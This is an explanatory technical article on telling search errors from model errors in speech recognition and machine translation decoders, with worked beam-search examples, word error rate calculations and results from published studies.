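# Search errors and model errors in sequence decoding

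## How a model scores outputs and a decoder searches for them

Speech recognisers, machine translation systems and language models mostly produce text one piece at a time, from left to right. In such a system, a model, nowadays a neural network, gives every possible output a numerical score, and a decoder searches for an output with a high score. A wrong word in a transcript can be a search error, where the decoder missed the highest-scoring output, or a model error, where the model scored a wrong output above the right one. Engineers distinguish the two because they need different fixes. A more thorough search uses more computing time on every input, while a better model requires data and training.

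### Scoring an output token by token

The unit of output is the token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The system picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the model might then give "the" a probability of 0.77. Generation is called autoregressive when each step takes the earlier output as part of its input. Speech recognition and translation work the same way, except that the model also receives the recording or the source sentence.

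The probability of a whole output then follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The continuation "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Long products of numbers below 1 become awkwardly small, so systems add logarithms instead, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. For an input x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of neural machine translation, write the log-probability as a sum:

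log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Every term in the sum is negative, because the output layer of such a network never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. The score therefore falls with each added token. This helps the decoder, as explained below, but it also puts long outputs at a disadvantage. Many systems correct for this by dividing the sum by the length of the output, and many speech recognisers add a weighted log-probability from a separate language model. More generally, the score is whatever total the decoder tries to maximise.

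The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks where the output stops. The model assigns it a probability at every step, as it does every other token. An output is partial until it ends with this token, which makes it complete. The end token can come first, so the empty output also has a score.

The usual aim is to return the mode, the complete output with the highest model score. Scoring every possible output to find it is infeasible. With a common vocabulary size of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ outputs of twenty tokens, or roughly 10⁹⁰, which Stahlberg and Byrne compare with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

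A decoder for an autoregressive network also cannot safely use the classic shortcut of comparing all partial outputs with the same length and last word and keeping only the best. The shortcut is safe when each word's probability depends only on the word before it, because those partial outputs then have the same probabilities for every continuation. In an autoregressive network, next-token probabilities depend on the entire text so far, so two partial outputs that end alike may continue quite differently, and dropping one may mean dropping the mode. Exact search, which guarantees the mode, exists for some of these models but is too slow for everyday use, so practical decoders approximate.

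### Greedy search and beam search

A small example shows how the approximation can go wrong. Suppose a recogniser has to transcribe a recording of two words. The model gives the first word as "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4. After "the", the second word is "cat" (0.40), "cap" (0.35) or "cab" (0.25). After "a", it is "cat" (0.90), "cap" (0.06) or "cab" (0.04). To leave the end token out of the sums, the example has the output end after the second word with probability 1, which no real network would assign. Six complete outputs are possible.

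| Output | First word | Second word | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| the cat | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| the cap | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 | −1.56 |
| the cab | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| a cap | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.024 | −3.73 |
| a cab | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

The mode is "a cat", with 0.36.

Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never revisits a choice. Here it picks "the", because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then "cat", because 0.40 is the largest of the three probabilities after "the". It returns "the cat", with probability 0.24. Three nouns share the probability of "the" fairly evenly, while nearly all the probability of "a" goes to "cat". Greedy search doesn't take this into account when it picks the first token, because it compares only 0.6 and 0.4.

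Beam search keeps several partial outputs instead of one, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. In *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing*, Gachot, Allgeuer and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Lowerre's 1976 doctoral thesis on a speech recogniser called Harpy. They describe it as still the expected method in speech recognition. Stahlberg and Byrne's version works as follows.

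1. Start with a single empty output, whose score is 0.
2. Extend every partial output on the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the log-probability of the new token to the score. Carry complete outputs over unchanged.
3. Rank the results, keep as many of the best as the beam width allows, and discard the rest.
4. If the best one is complete, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With a beam width of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000, beam search produces up to 160,000 candidates when it extends its partial outputs by one token, then keeps only five. A beam width of 1 gives greedy search.

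In the example, beam search with width 2 first keeps both "the" (0.6) and "a" (0.4). It then extends them to all six two-word outputs and keeps the two best, "a cat" (0.36) and "the cat" (0.24). The decoder adds the end token to both and returns "a cat", the mode.

Discarding partial outputs in this way is called pruning. When greedy search prunes "a", it loses every output that begins with "a", including one it would have ranked first if it had got that far. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of memorised text, states that an output must have a competitive running total at every step to avoid being pruned. A high final score does not help if the start is weak. A beam of width 2 kept the best output in the example only because there were just two first words to choose from. If the best output had begun with the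 third most probable word, that beam would have lost it. Widening the beam makes such losses rarer but does not rule them out, and the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the width.

The stopping rule also matters, though papers often omit it. Under the rule in step 4, no partial output still on the beam can overtake the returned output, because scores only fall as outputs grow. Any better output must extend a partial output that was already pruned. Other decoders stop as soon as any output on the beam reaches the end token, or apply some other test, so two systems with the same beam width may run different searches. Gachot and colleagues point out that "beam search" now covers many variants, which differ especially in how they terminate.

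Many language models generate text by sampling instead of searching for the mode. They draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A sampler using the numbers above would return "the cap" about one time in five. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) compared sampling with beam search on short answers to questions. They found that 30–50% of sampled answers repeated earlier ones, whereas beam search always produces distinct candidates, which is useful when a later stage has to choose among them.

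### Candidate lists, lattices and the word error rate

A decoder can keep several outputs as well as the best one. The complete outputs left at the end of the search, with their scores, form an n-best list. In the example with beam width 2, the list is "a cat", "the cat". A second model can then choose again from the list, which is called rescoring. This lets a system use a model that would be too slow or cumbersome to run during the search itself. In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) report an improvement from rescoring on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. On the harder of its two test sets, their recogniser got 5.33% of words wrong with greedy search and 4.50% when a language model rescored its candidates.

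Lists are wasteful because neighbouring entries often differ in a single word. A lattice stores the alternatives as a graph in which they share their common parts. *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs* (2017) defines it as a directed graph without cycles, with one start node, one end node and a word on each node between them. Every path from start to end spells out one output. The six outputs of the example take twelve words as a list but five as a lattice, because "the" and "a" can both lead to the same three nouns. The saving grows quickly with length. Ten positions with two alternatives each take twenty word nodes and encode 1,024 outputs. In practice, a lattice holds several orders of magnitude more candidates than an n-best list of workable size, according to *Finding consensus in speech recognition*. When a system has a lattice, its n-best list is the N most likely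 word sequences in it, as *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) defines the term.

Large systems often use these methods in stages. *LightBeam* (2026) describes one such decoder for speech neuroprostheses, devices that turn brain signals into words. Beam search with a cut-down language model, which predicts each word from the four before it, produces a lattice. The full version of the same language model rescores the lattice. A much larger neural language model then scores the 100 best candidates, and the decoder combines all the scores to choose the output. Each stage works only with the candidates it receives, so if the first beam search prunes the right sentence, rescoring can't recover it.

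So far nothing has said which output is right. For that one needs a reference, the output taken as correct, such as a human transcript. The standard measure of distance from it in speech recognition is the word error rate, or WER. It starts from the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from the reference, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

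WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a recorded telephone call in which "phone upstairs last night" was transcribed as "form of stores last night". The full line has six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions against a thirteen-word reference, so the word error rate (WER) is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100% when the output has enough extra words. WER also weights all words equally, so a wrong "of" counts as much as a wrong "Tuesday".

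WER and score are easy to confuse. The decoder tries to maximise the score, which the model computes without a transcript. WER measures how much the output differs from the transcript and does not depend on the model's score. If the speaker in the example said "a cat", greedy search's output, "the cat", has a WER of 50%, and finding the higher-scoring output would have reduced it to zero. If the speaker said "the cat", greedy search's output is correct and the higher-scoring output has a WER of 50%.

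An engineer working on a real system faces much the same problem, but without a table of all possible scores. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Latents*, tested a current speech recogniser built on a large language model. Averaged over eight test sets, its WER was 6.57% with greedy search and 6.36% with a beam width of 5, which took about five times as much computation. The beam may have pruned better transcripts that had higher scores, or the model may give its highest scores to the wrong words, in which case a wider beam would only find those words more reliably. WER alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the engineer can't tell from it whether to work on the search or the model.

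## What counts as a search error and what counts as a model error

Telling the two causes apart takes three sequences: the output o that the decoder returned, the mode m and the reference r. With s(y) for the score of a sequence y, the definitions are:

- Search error: s(o) < s(m). The output scores lower than the mode.
- Model error: s(r) < s(m). Some wrong output scores higher than the reference.

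A decoder makes a search error when its output is not the mode, the sequence the model scores highest. This doesn't depend on the reference, so a decoder can make a search error on a recording that nobody has transcribed. A model error occurs when the mode differs from the reference. It exists before any decoder runs, so a more thorough search cannot remove it. Both definitions assume that the decoder is meant to return the mode, so they don't apply to a sampler, which draws sequences according to their probability.

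Neither error implies the other. Leaving ties aside, a wrong output involves at least one of them, because without either error the output and the reference would both be the mode. A correct output involves both errors or neither, because the output and the reference are then the same sequence, and both errors occur if that sequence scores below the mode. A correct output therefore does not prove that the search found the mode or that the model ranked the reference first.

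### The cases in the six-output example

In the earlier example, greedy search returned "the cat" (0.24) and beam search with width 2 returned the mode, "a cat" (0.36). What kind of error each decoder made depends on what the speaker said.

| Reference | Decoder | Output | Search error | Model error | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | greedy | the cat | yes | no | 1 |
| a cat | beam, width 2 | a cat | no | no | 0 |
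| the cat | greedy | the cat | yes | yes | 0 |
| the cat | beam, width 2 | a cat | no | yes | 1 |
| the cap | greedy | the cat | yes | yes | 1 |
| the cap | beam, width 2 | a cat | no | yes | 2 |

If the speaker said "a cat", greedy search makes a pure search error, which the wider beam removes.

If the speaker said "the cat", greedy search makes both errors and they cancel. The transcript looks faultless until someone improves the search.

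If the reference is "the cap" (0.21), both errors are present and the output is wrong. A search that found the mode would make the output worse, since the mode has two wrong words and greedy search's output has only one. Removing the model error would require raising the probability of "the cap" above that of "a cat", but a much smaller change would correct the transcript. If the model gave "cap" 0.40 after "the" and "cat" 0.35, greedy search would return "the cap". The mode would still be "a cat", so both errors would remain but cancel each other out.

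### Germann's classes of error

Germann, Jahr and colleagues counted search errors in a real system in *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (2001). They define a search error as a case where the decoder returns one translation although another has a higher probability. They also repeat a warning from Wang and Waibel (1997) that search errors are hard to detect, because the only way to show that an output is suboptimal is to produce a higher-scoring one. Failing to find a better output doesn't prove that none exists, since the second search may have missed it too. Speech researchers often check whether the reference scores higher, but only an exact search can establish that an output is the mode.

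Germann and colleagues ran three decoders to translate French into English, all using the same score. The score of an English sentence was its probability under a language model multiplied by the probability of the French sentence given the English one under a translation model.

The stack decoder builds a translation word by word, as beam search does, but it can translate the French words in any order. It keeps a separate queue of partial translations for each subset of French words already translated, so it compares each partial translation only with others that cover the same words.

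The greedy decoder differs from the greedy search described earlier. It starts with a complete word-for-word translation and repeatedly makes the single change that raises the score most, such as retranslating a word or two or swapping two segments. For "Bien entendu, il parle de une belle victoire", it started with "Well heard, it talking a beautiful victory", scored 77,421 alternatives, and ended with "Quite naturally, he talks about a great victory". It stops when no single change raises the score, and the resulting translation may score well below the mode.

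The third decoder is exact. It treats translation as a variant of the travelling salesman problem, in which each French word is a city and each possible English translation of it is a hotel in that city. The distances between hotels are negative log-probabilities, so the shortest tour that visits every city gives the mode. Germann and colleagues wrote this as an integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem, and solved it with off-the-shelf software. The decoder took 47.5 seconds on average for a six-word sentence and 499 seconds for an eight-word one, compared with 0.79 and 5.67 seconds for the stack decoder.

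Once the mode was known, a human judge could assess both it and the output of each faster decoder. A translation counted as perfect if it gave the full meaning in flawless English. This gives six classes, shown here with the number of sentences in each, out of 101 for each length.

| Class | Output is the mode | Mode is perfect | Output is perfect | Stack, 6 words | Greedy, 6 words | Stack, 8 words | Greedy, 8 words |
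|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | yes | yes | yes | 43 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Pure model error | yes | no | no | 53 | 45 | 57 | 38 |
| Deadly search error | no | yes | no | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fortuitous search error | no | no | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless search error | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compound error | no | no | no | 4 | 10 | 15 | 33 |

Five of the classes match cases in the small example. "A cat" gave a deadly search error under greedy search, "the cat" a fortuitous one, and "the cap" a compound error. The harmless search error is new because it requires two different perfect translations, which a comparison with a single reference does not allow.

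On eight-word sentences, the greedy decoder missed the mode 43 times out of 101. Only 4 of those errors turned a perfect translation into an imperfect one, while 5 did the reverse. In the 33 compound errors, exact search would have replaced one faulty translation with another. The greedy decoder got 75 sentences wrong, and the exact decoder 74 or 76. The exact decoder's total is uncertain because the mode is counted as perfect for 27 sentences in the stack decoder's row and 25 in the greedy decoder's, though the two counts should match. Removing 43 search errors therefore changed the number of wrong translations by at most one, and the direction is unclear.

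*Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2004), an extended version of the paper, adds BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. On the eight-word sentences, the exact decoder scored 0.157, and the stack decoder, with 20 search errors, scored 0.162. Germann and colleagues regard these figures as rough because the test set was small.

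They concluded that significant improvement would come from better models, and cited the column of pure model errors. For the greedy decoder on eight-word sentences, that column accounts for only about half of the wrong translations, 38 of 75. But compound errors also involve a faulty model, and including them brings the total to 71. The evidence for their conclusion is therefore stronger than that column alone shows, at least for short sentences and their simple language model, which predicted each word only from the one before.

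Even their exact decoder is exact only for a particular score. The translation model's full probability for a sentence sums over every way of matching the French words to the English ones. Computing that sum takes too much computation, so the decoders use the single best matching instead. The translation that scores highest this way may not have the highest full probability. Many speech recognisers take the same shortcut. Those studied in *A Systematic Comparison of Search Space Complexity and Efficiency* (Berger, Kleppel and Schlüter, 2026) score a transcript by the best way of lining up its tokens with the recording. A claim that a decoder made a search error must therefore specify which score it was maximising.

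### Dividing model error among the components

Speech researchers made a similar distinction, but they also wanted to know which part of the model was at fault. Recognisers of the 1990s combined an acoustic model, which scores how well the sounds fit the words, with a language model, which scores the words as text. A handbook from EAGLES (1997), a European group on standards for language engineering, lists the possible sources of a recognition error. Three are acoustic: the analysis of the signal, the models of individual speech sounds, and the pronunciation lexicon, where a wrong entry makes a word hard to recognise. The others are the language model and the search. According to the handbook, search errors disappear with enough search effort. This is true, but the output may still contain the wrong words, as the example of "the cap" showed.

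In *Error-responsive modifications to speech recognizers*, Chase, Rosenfeld and Ward (1994) described a technique for identifying which of these components caused an error. It drew their attention to word sequences that were absent from the language model's training data, and one of the two changes they then made to the decoder cut word errors by up to 4%. In a doctoral thesis, *Error-Responsive Feedback Mechanisms for Speech Recognizers*, Chase (1997) developed the technique into a system for recordings with known transcripts.

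The method, error region analysis, works on stretches of speech rather than whole sentences. Hirsimäki and Kurimo (2009) applied it to Finnish telephone speech in *Analysing Recognition Errors in Unlimited-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. They lined up the output with the reference, marked each stretch where the two differed, and compared the acoustic and language model scores of both versions. In one such region the recogniser had inserted a single letter, n. The log-probabilities were:

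| | Acoustic model | Language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −386.1 | −217.45 | −603.55 |
| Reference | −398.3 | −214.01 | −612.31 |

The language model scored the reference better by 3.44, but the acoustic model scored the output better by 12.2, so the output had the better total. The analysis therefore assigns this region to the acoustic model. It assigns other regions to the language model, or to both models if both scored the output better. If the reference has the better total, the decoder must have pruned it, and the region counts as a search error.

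Hirsimäki and Kurimo counted wrong letters instead of wrong words because Finnish words are long. They counted these errors for a basic recogniser, again after adapting its acoustic model to each speaker, and again after training the acoustic model further to discriminate between competing transcripts.

| Region assigned to | Basic | With speaker adaptation | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
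| Both models | 962 | 909 | 783 |
| Acoustic model only | 1,059 | 709 | 727 |
| Language model only | 623 | 597 | 425 |
| Search | 82 | 60 | 15 |
| Total | 2,726 | 2,275 | 1,950 |

Speaker adaptation mostly reduced the acoustic model's share, as expected. The further training also changed only the acoustic model, yet its share rose slightly, while the language model's fell by more than a quarter. This makes sense because the decoder compares total scores, so a sharper acoustic model can outweigh a language model that scores a wrong word above the correct one. The labels identify which component gave the wrong words better scores, but improving the other component may be the easiest fix. Search errors also fell, from 82 letters to 15, even though the reported changes were to the acoustic model. The two kinds of error are defined separately, but changing the model can change how many search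 errors a decoder makes.

### References the system cannot produce

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, the decoder could not have returned the reference. A recogniser restricted to a fixed list of words cannot transcribe a name missing from the list, and a translation system that limits how far words may move cannot produce some word orders. Such a reference has no score, or in effect a score of minus infinity, so failing to return it is a model error by the definition above, but adjusting the scores of the available outputs would not fix it.

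*A Systematic Analysis of Translation Model Search Spaces* (Auli, Lopez and colleagues, 2009) calls this case an induction error. It divides a translation system into rules that determine the possible outputs, weights that score them, and a search. Induction errors come from the rules, model errors from the weights, and search errors from the search.

The system translated French by replacing stretches of words with English ones from a learned table. Following common practice, it considered only the 20 most probable translations of each stretch. The table listed 288 translations of "problème". "Problem" ranked first, with a probability of 0.71, while "challenge" ranked 25th and "dilemma" 105th. The system could therefore never translate "problème" as "challenge" or "dilemma", even where one of them would have fitted well.

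To measure the effect, Auli and colleagues switched off beam pruning and forced the decoder towards the reference for each of 2,000 test sentences. Raising the limit from 20 translations to 50 increased the number of references it could produce by more than 30%, and removing the limit nearly tripled it. Some of the gain was spurious, because in a sample of twenty newly reachable references, nine relied on sound translations and the rest on accidents in the table, such as "la" (the) translated as "their". Auli and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also strict, since one missing comma makes a reference unreachable.

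In *Assessing Phrase-Based Translation Models with Oracle Decoding*, Wisniewski, Allauzen and Yvon (2010) looked for the closest translation to each reference that a phrase-based system could produce. In their most favourable setting, English to French, the system could exactly reproduce only 26% of the references. Yet the closest translations contained 93% of the reference words, so most of the references that the system could not reproduce differed from its closest translations by only a few words.

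The two papers define search errors differently. Auli and colleagues treat the limit of 20 translations as part of the rules, so they count a good translation lost to it as an induction error. Wisniewski and colleagues count it as a search error when restrictions on the search space exclude the best-scoring translation. Either convention works if one states which set of outputs the mode is taken over. Germann's exact decoder, for instance, considered only ten translations per word, so its count of zero search errors applies only to that restricted set.

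Neural models that build words from smaller tokens have largely removed the vocabulary limit, since they can spell out an unfamiliar name and give every token some probability. Engineers sometimes restore the limit. Berger and colleagues compared a recogniser that could output any sequence of word pieces with the same recogniser restricted to words in a lexicon. Without a separate language model, the restriction lowered the word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set from 7.1% to 6.6%. A lexicon makes some reference transcripts impossible to output, but it also excludes misspelt words that would otherwise outscore the right ones, and the second effect was larger here.

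### Wrong references and references that are not unique

The definitions assume that the reference is correct, but sometimes it isn't. Wisniewski and colleagues found a French reference that translated the state of Nevada as "n'évadiez", a form of the verb for "escape". Another translated "Monday" as "la veille", the day before, which made sense only in context. They checked 800 references by hand and found more than 133 that either contained an obvious error or were beyond what a system of this kind could produce. If a system translates "Nevada" correctly and the reference does not, the comparison counts the correct translation as a model error.

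Speech recognition has similar cases. Of the 1,950 wrong letters that remained in the best Finnish system, Hirsimäki and Kurimo judged that 37 came from regions where the output could count as correct. Another 131 came from poor pronunciation or from speakers correcting themselves, where it is unclear whether the transcript should give the word the speaker said or the one they meant. In translation, a sentence also usually has several good translations, so a mode that differs from the reference may still be perfect. Germann's judge avoided this problem by assessing the translations directly, which required reading every one.

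A faulty reference can create or hide a model error, but it does not affect whether the output scores below the mode. It affects the count of search errors only when researchers use the reference to detect them, as Berger and colleagues do by counting a search error when the output is wrong and the correct transcript scores higher. A faulty reference can then make them miss a search error, but it cannot make them count one that did not occur, because any available output that scores higher, right or wrong, proves that the decoder missed the mode.

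## Comparing the score of the reference with the score of the output

With a reference to hand, an engineer can look for both kinds of error without an exact search. The model can score any sequence of tokens, whether or not the decoder considered it, so it can score the reference too. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for machine-learning engineers, calls the resulting comparison the Optimization Verification test. For each recording or source sentence:

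1. Run the decoder and keep its output o with its score s(o).
2. If the output is correct, go on to the next input.
3. Feed the reference r through the model to get its score s(r).
4. If s(r) > s(o), count a search error. If s(o) > s(r), count a model error.

In step 3 the engineer supplies the reference up to each position, instead of letting the model choose tokens, and records the log-probability of the reference's next token. The engineer then adds up these log-probabilities, including the one for the end token. This takes about as much computation as greedy search, since both follow only one sequence.

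In Ng's example, a system transcribes a recording of "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If the model scores the correct sentence higher than the output, beam search missed it, and Ng suggests a wider beam. Otherwise, Ng recommends working on the model.

### What each verdict proves

By definition, no sequence scores higher than the mode m. If the reference r outscores the output o, then s(m) ≥ s(r) > s(o), so the output is not the mode and the decoder made a search error. If a wrong output outscores the reference, then s(m) ≥ s(o) > s(r), so the reference is not the mode and there is a model error. Neither test gives false positives if the scores are correct.

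The test can still miss errors. If no two different sequences have the same score, the three sequences can be ranked by score in six ways, where "=" means that two of them are the same sequence.

| Order of scores | Search error | Model error | The test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o = r = m | no | no | nothing |
| o < r = m | yes | no | a search error |
| r < o = m | no | yes | a model error |
| r < o < m | yes | yes | a model error |
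| o < r < m | yes | yes | a search error |
| o = r < m | yes | yes | nothing |

Both errors are present in each of the last three rows, but the test finds at most one of them, so both counts are lower bounds. The test misses a search error when the output scores below the mode but at least as high as the reference. It misses a model error when the reference scores above the output but below the mode, or when the output matches the reference and both score below the mode. Koch and colleagues, who use the same count, say that it can't include all search errors because the highest possible score is unknown.

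The six-output example shows how many errors the test misses. Greedy search returns "the cat" (0.24) whatever the speaker said, and any of the six outputs could be the reference, so there are six cases. The mode is "a cat" (0.36), so greedy search makes a search error in all six, but the test detects only the one where the speaker said "a cat". Five of the cases also have a model error, and the test detects four of these. It misses the one where the speaker said "the cat", because the transcript is correct and step 2 skips it.

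Beam search with width 2 returns the mode, and the test then counts all five model errors, up from four, although the model is the same. Neither decoder produces the order o < r < m. A worse decoder would produce it by returning "the cap" (0.21) when the speaker said "the cat". The test would then count a search error and miss that "a cat" outscores the reference.

Ties aside, the comparison labels every wrong output as either a search error or a model error, so the two counts add up to the number of wrong outputs. Ng treats them roughly as shares of the blame, reasoning that if 95% of the errors come from the scoring function and 5% from the search, a better search could realistically remove only about 5%. This follows if only an exact match with the reference counts as correct. When a wrong output outscores the reference, the mode does too, and even an exact search would not return the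 reference. The number of outputs labeled search errors is therefore a lower bound on how many search errors occurred, but an upper bound on how many wrong outputs an exact search could turn into the reference.

The upper bound doesn't hold for word errors. Suppose the speaker said "a cab" (0.016). Greedy search returns "the cat", which scores higher than the reference, so this counts as a model error. But the wider beam returns "a cat", which has one wrong word instead of two.

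### Counts from real systems

The comparison is older than neural models. In *Decoding Algorithm in Statistical Machine Translation* (1997), Wang and Waibel applied it to German sentences about scheduling meetings. Human judges first decided which English translations were wrong, counting a translation with small faults as half an error. With the simpler of two translation models, the system made 48.5 errors on 120 sentences, and in 44 of those errors its output scored higher than the sample translation.

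Wang and Waibel took this only as a hint that the model caused the error, since another correct translation might have scored higher than both. The result is still a model error relative to the one sample translation, but it is weaker evidence about the model than it would be in speech recognition, where the transcript determines nearly every word of the correct output.

In neural translation, an output that scores higher than the reference may still be a good translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that the model gave human references much lower scores, on average, than the outputs of beam search. But when professional translators compared the two for English to French, they preferred the system's translation in 46.4% of cases and the reference in 42.0%. Anyone who skipped step 2 and treated every higher-scoring output as a model error would have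 misclassified many good translations.

*Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition* (Zeyer, Irie and colleagues, 2018) applied the test to a neural speech recogniser. Older recognisers could keep thousands of partial outputs at a time. The new attention models, which output word pieces one by one using the whole recording, usually kept about ten. To find out whether such narrow beams were losing correct transcripts, Zeyer and colleagues ran their recogniser on LibriSpeech without a separate language model and counted the recordings whose reference scored higher than the output.

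| Beam width | Counted search errors, easier test set | WER | Counted search errors, harder test set | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.07% | 4.87% | 1.70% | 15.49% |
| 8 | 0.76% | 4.87% | 1.02% | 15.39% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 4.86% | 0.58% | 15.37% |
| 32 | 0.19% | 4.86% | 0.20% | 15.34% |

On the harder set, the widest beam removed almost nine tenths of the counted search errors, but the WER fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Zeyer and colleagues concluded that they seemed to have a model problem, not a search problem. They noted that they had counted only failures to reach the reference, not failures to reach some other output with a lower WER, as in the "a cab" case.

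The WER column partly answers the caveat. If the beam of 4 had often pruned higher-scoring transcripts with fewer wrong words, a beam of 32 should have recovered some of them and lowered the WER further. The column doesn't show what a far wider search would find. The numbers are also a poor measure of how often the decoder reached the mode, because an output that outscores the reference isn't counted as a search error even if another transcript scores higher still. In translation, Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search and found that beam search missed the mode for more than half of the sentences.

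The 2018 result also depends on the score. Berger and colleagues made the same count for a transducer, a recogniser that moves through the recording frame by frame and emits tokens as it goes, combined with a large external language model. Their decoder pruned in two ways: it capped the number of partial outputs, and it discarded any that trailed the current best by more than a set threshold. These are their results on the harder LibriSpeech development set:

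| Score threshold | Maximum beam | Counted search errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24.1% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 20.3% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 128 | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 12 | 256 | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Here the narrow search made the results worse. The language model adds its score only when a word is complete, so total scores jump at word ends, and a tight threshold can discard a partial output that would have scored higher in the end. Without an external language model, Berger and colleagues already got their best WER with greedy search. A beam that is large enough for a recogniser alone may therefore be much too small with a language model.

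The setting in the second row produced fewer counted search errors than greedy search but a higher WER, so a lower count does not always mean better quality.

### Using the count to check a decoder

A new model often comes with a new decoder, and either could cause bad transcripts. *Monotonic Segmental Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zeyer, Schmitt et al., 2022) describes a recogniser that cuts the recording into consecutive segments, one per token, and uses only the current segment to predict that token. Its decoder has to search over the segment boundaries as well as the words. As a sanity check on the search, most of the paper's comparisons list the percentage of sequences in which the reference outscored the output, next to the WERs.

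In an early experiment, they restricted a trained attention model's attention to segments. On telephone speech, the WER rose from 15.9% to 48.8%, while counted search errors stayed at 1.0%. The decoder was evidently not pruning transcripts that scored better than its output, at least not correct ones, so they looked at the scores token by token. In one recording, the output had dropped the words "you know". The restriction had improved the reference's total score from −1.71 to −1.44, but the transcript without those words scored −0.54. The model gave good scores to segments that covered several words even when only some of those words were transcribed.

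They then trained segmental models from the start and tried several ways of scoring segment length. A small neural network that predicts where each segment ends brought the WER down to 17.1%, with counted search errors at 0.0%. A model with no length component also had 0.0% counted search errors, but its WER was 35.4%. The count is zero whenever no reference outscores the output, as happens when a model gives very high scores to bad transcripts.

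Zeyer and colleagues also compared two searches for the same segmental models. The simple search prunes all partial outputs against each other at every frame, while the more careful one prunes only those that have just finished a segment.

| Model | Search | Counted search errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without silence tokens | simple | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Without silence tokens | careful | 0.0% | 14.1% |
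| With silence tokens | simple | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| With silence tokens | careful | 0.0% | 17.1% |

For the model that also transcribes silences, the careful search removed every counted search error but made the transcripts worse. Zeyer and colleagues call this unexpected and say the model looks worse, but that the result needs further investigation. The result would fit with fortuitous search errors, where the simple search missed wrong transcripts that had high scores.

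### Making the two scores comparable

The proofs above use a single function s for all three sequences. In practice, the decoder often computes the output's score and a separate program computes the reference's. If the two programs compute different functions, comparing their scores can't establish whether an error is a search error or a model error.

Another recording from the segmental study shows the effect of leaving out a term. This version of the model scored each segment's length by how far it was from the token's average.

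| | Token scores | Length scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1.75 | −17.85 | −19.60 |
| Output | −2.90 | −10.52 | −13.42 |

This is a model error, because the decoder maximised the total score, and the output's total is much higher than the reference's. An engineer who compared only the token scores would count it as a search error, because the reference scores higher on those.

External language models bring the same risk. In the transducer experiment, Berger and colleagues added 0.8 times the language model's log-probability to the recogniser's own and subtracted 0.2 times an estimate of what the recogniser had learned about which tokens follow which. Log-probabilities are negative, so a reference scored without the language model gets too high a score, and the test counts search errors that never happened.

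**Length normalisation.** Dividing scores by length can also change whether an error is classed as a search error or a model error. Suppose a ten-token reference has a total score of −5.0 and a six-token output has a total of −3.6. The output has the higher total, but the reference has the higher score per token (−0.5 versus −0.6). If the decoder ranked outputs by total score, this is a model error. If it ranked them by score per token, it is a search error.

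Some decoders also apply rules that aren't part of any score. *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* (2020) describes decoding with length normalisation and a threshold on the end token, which stops outputs from ending too early. If such a rule excludes the reference, the reference may outscore every output the decoder can return. The test result then counts as a search error, even though a wider beam can't remove it.

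A model may be able to produce the same text through several alignments or tokenisations. A transducer's full probability for a text, for example, is the sum over every alignment of its tokens with the recording. Beam search adds up only the alignments it has kept, so the probability it reports is approximate, as *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) notes. Comparing this partial sum with the full sum for the reference favours the reference. Scoring the output again after decoding, with the same program that scores the reference, corrects this.

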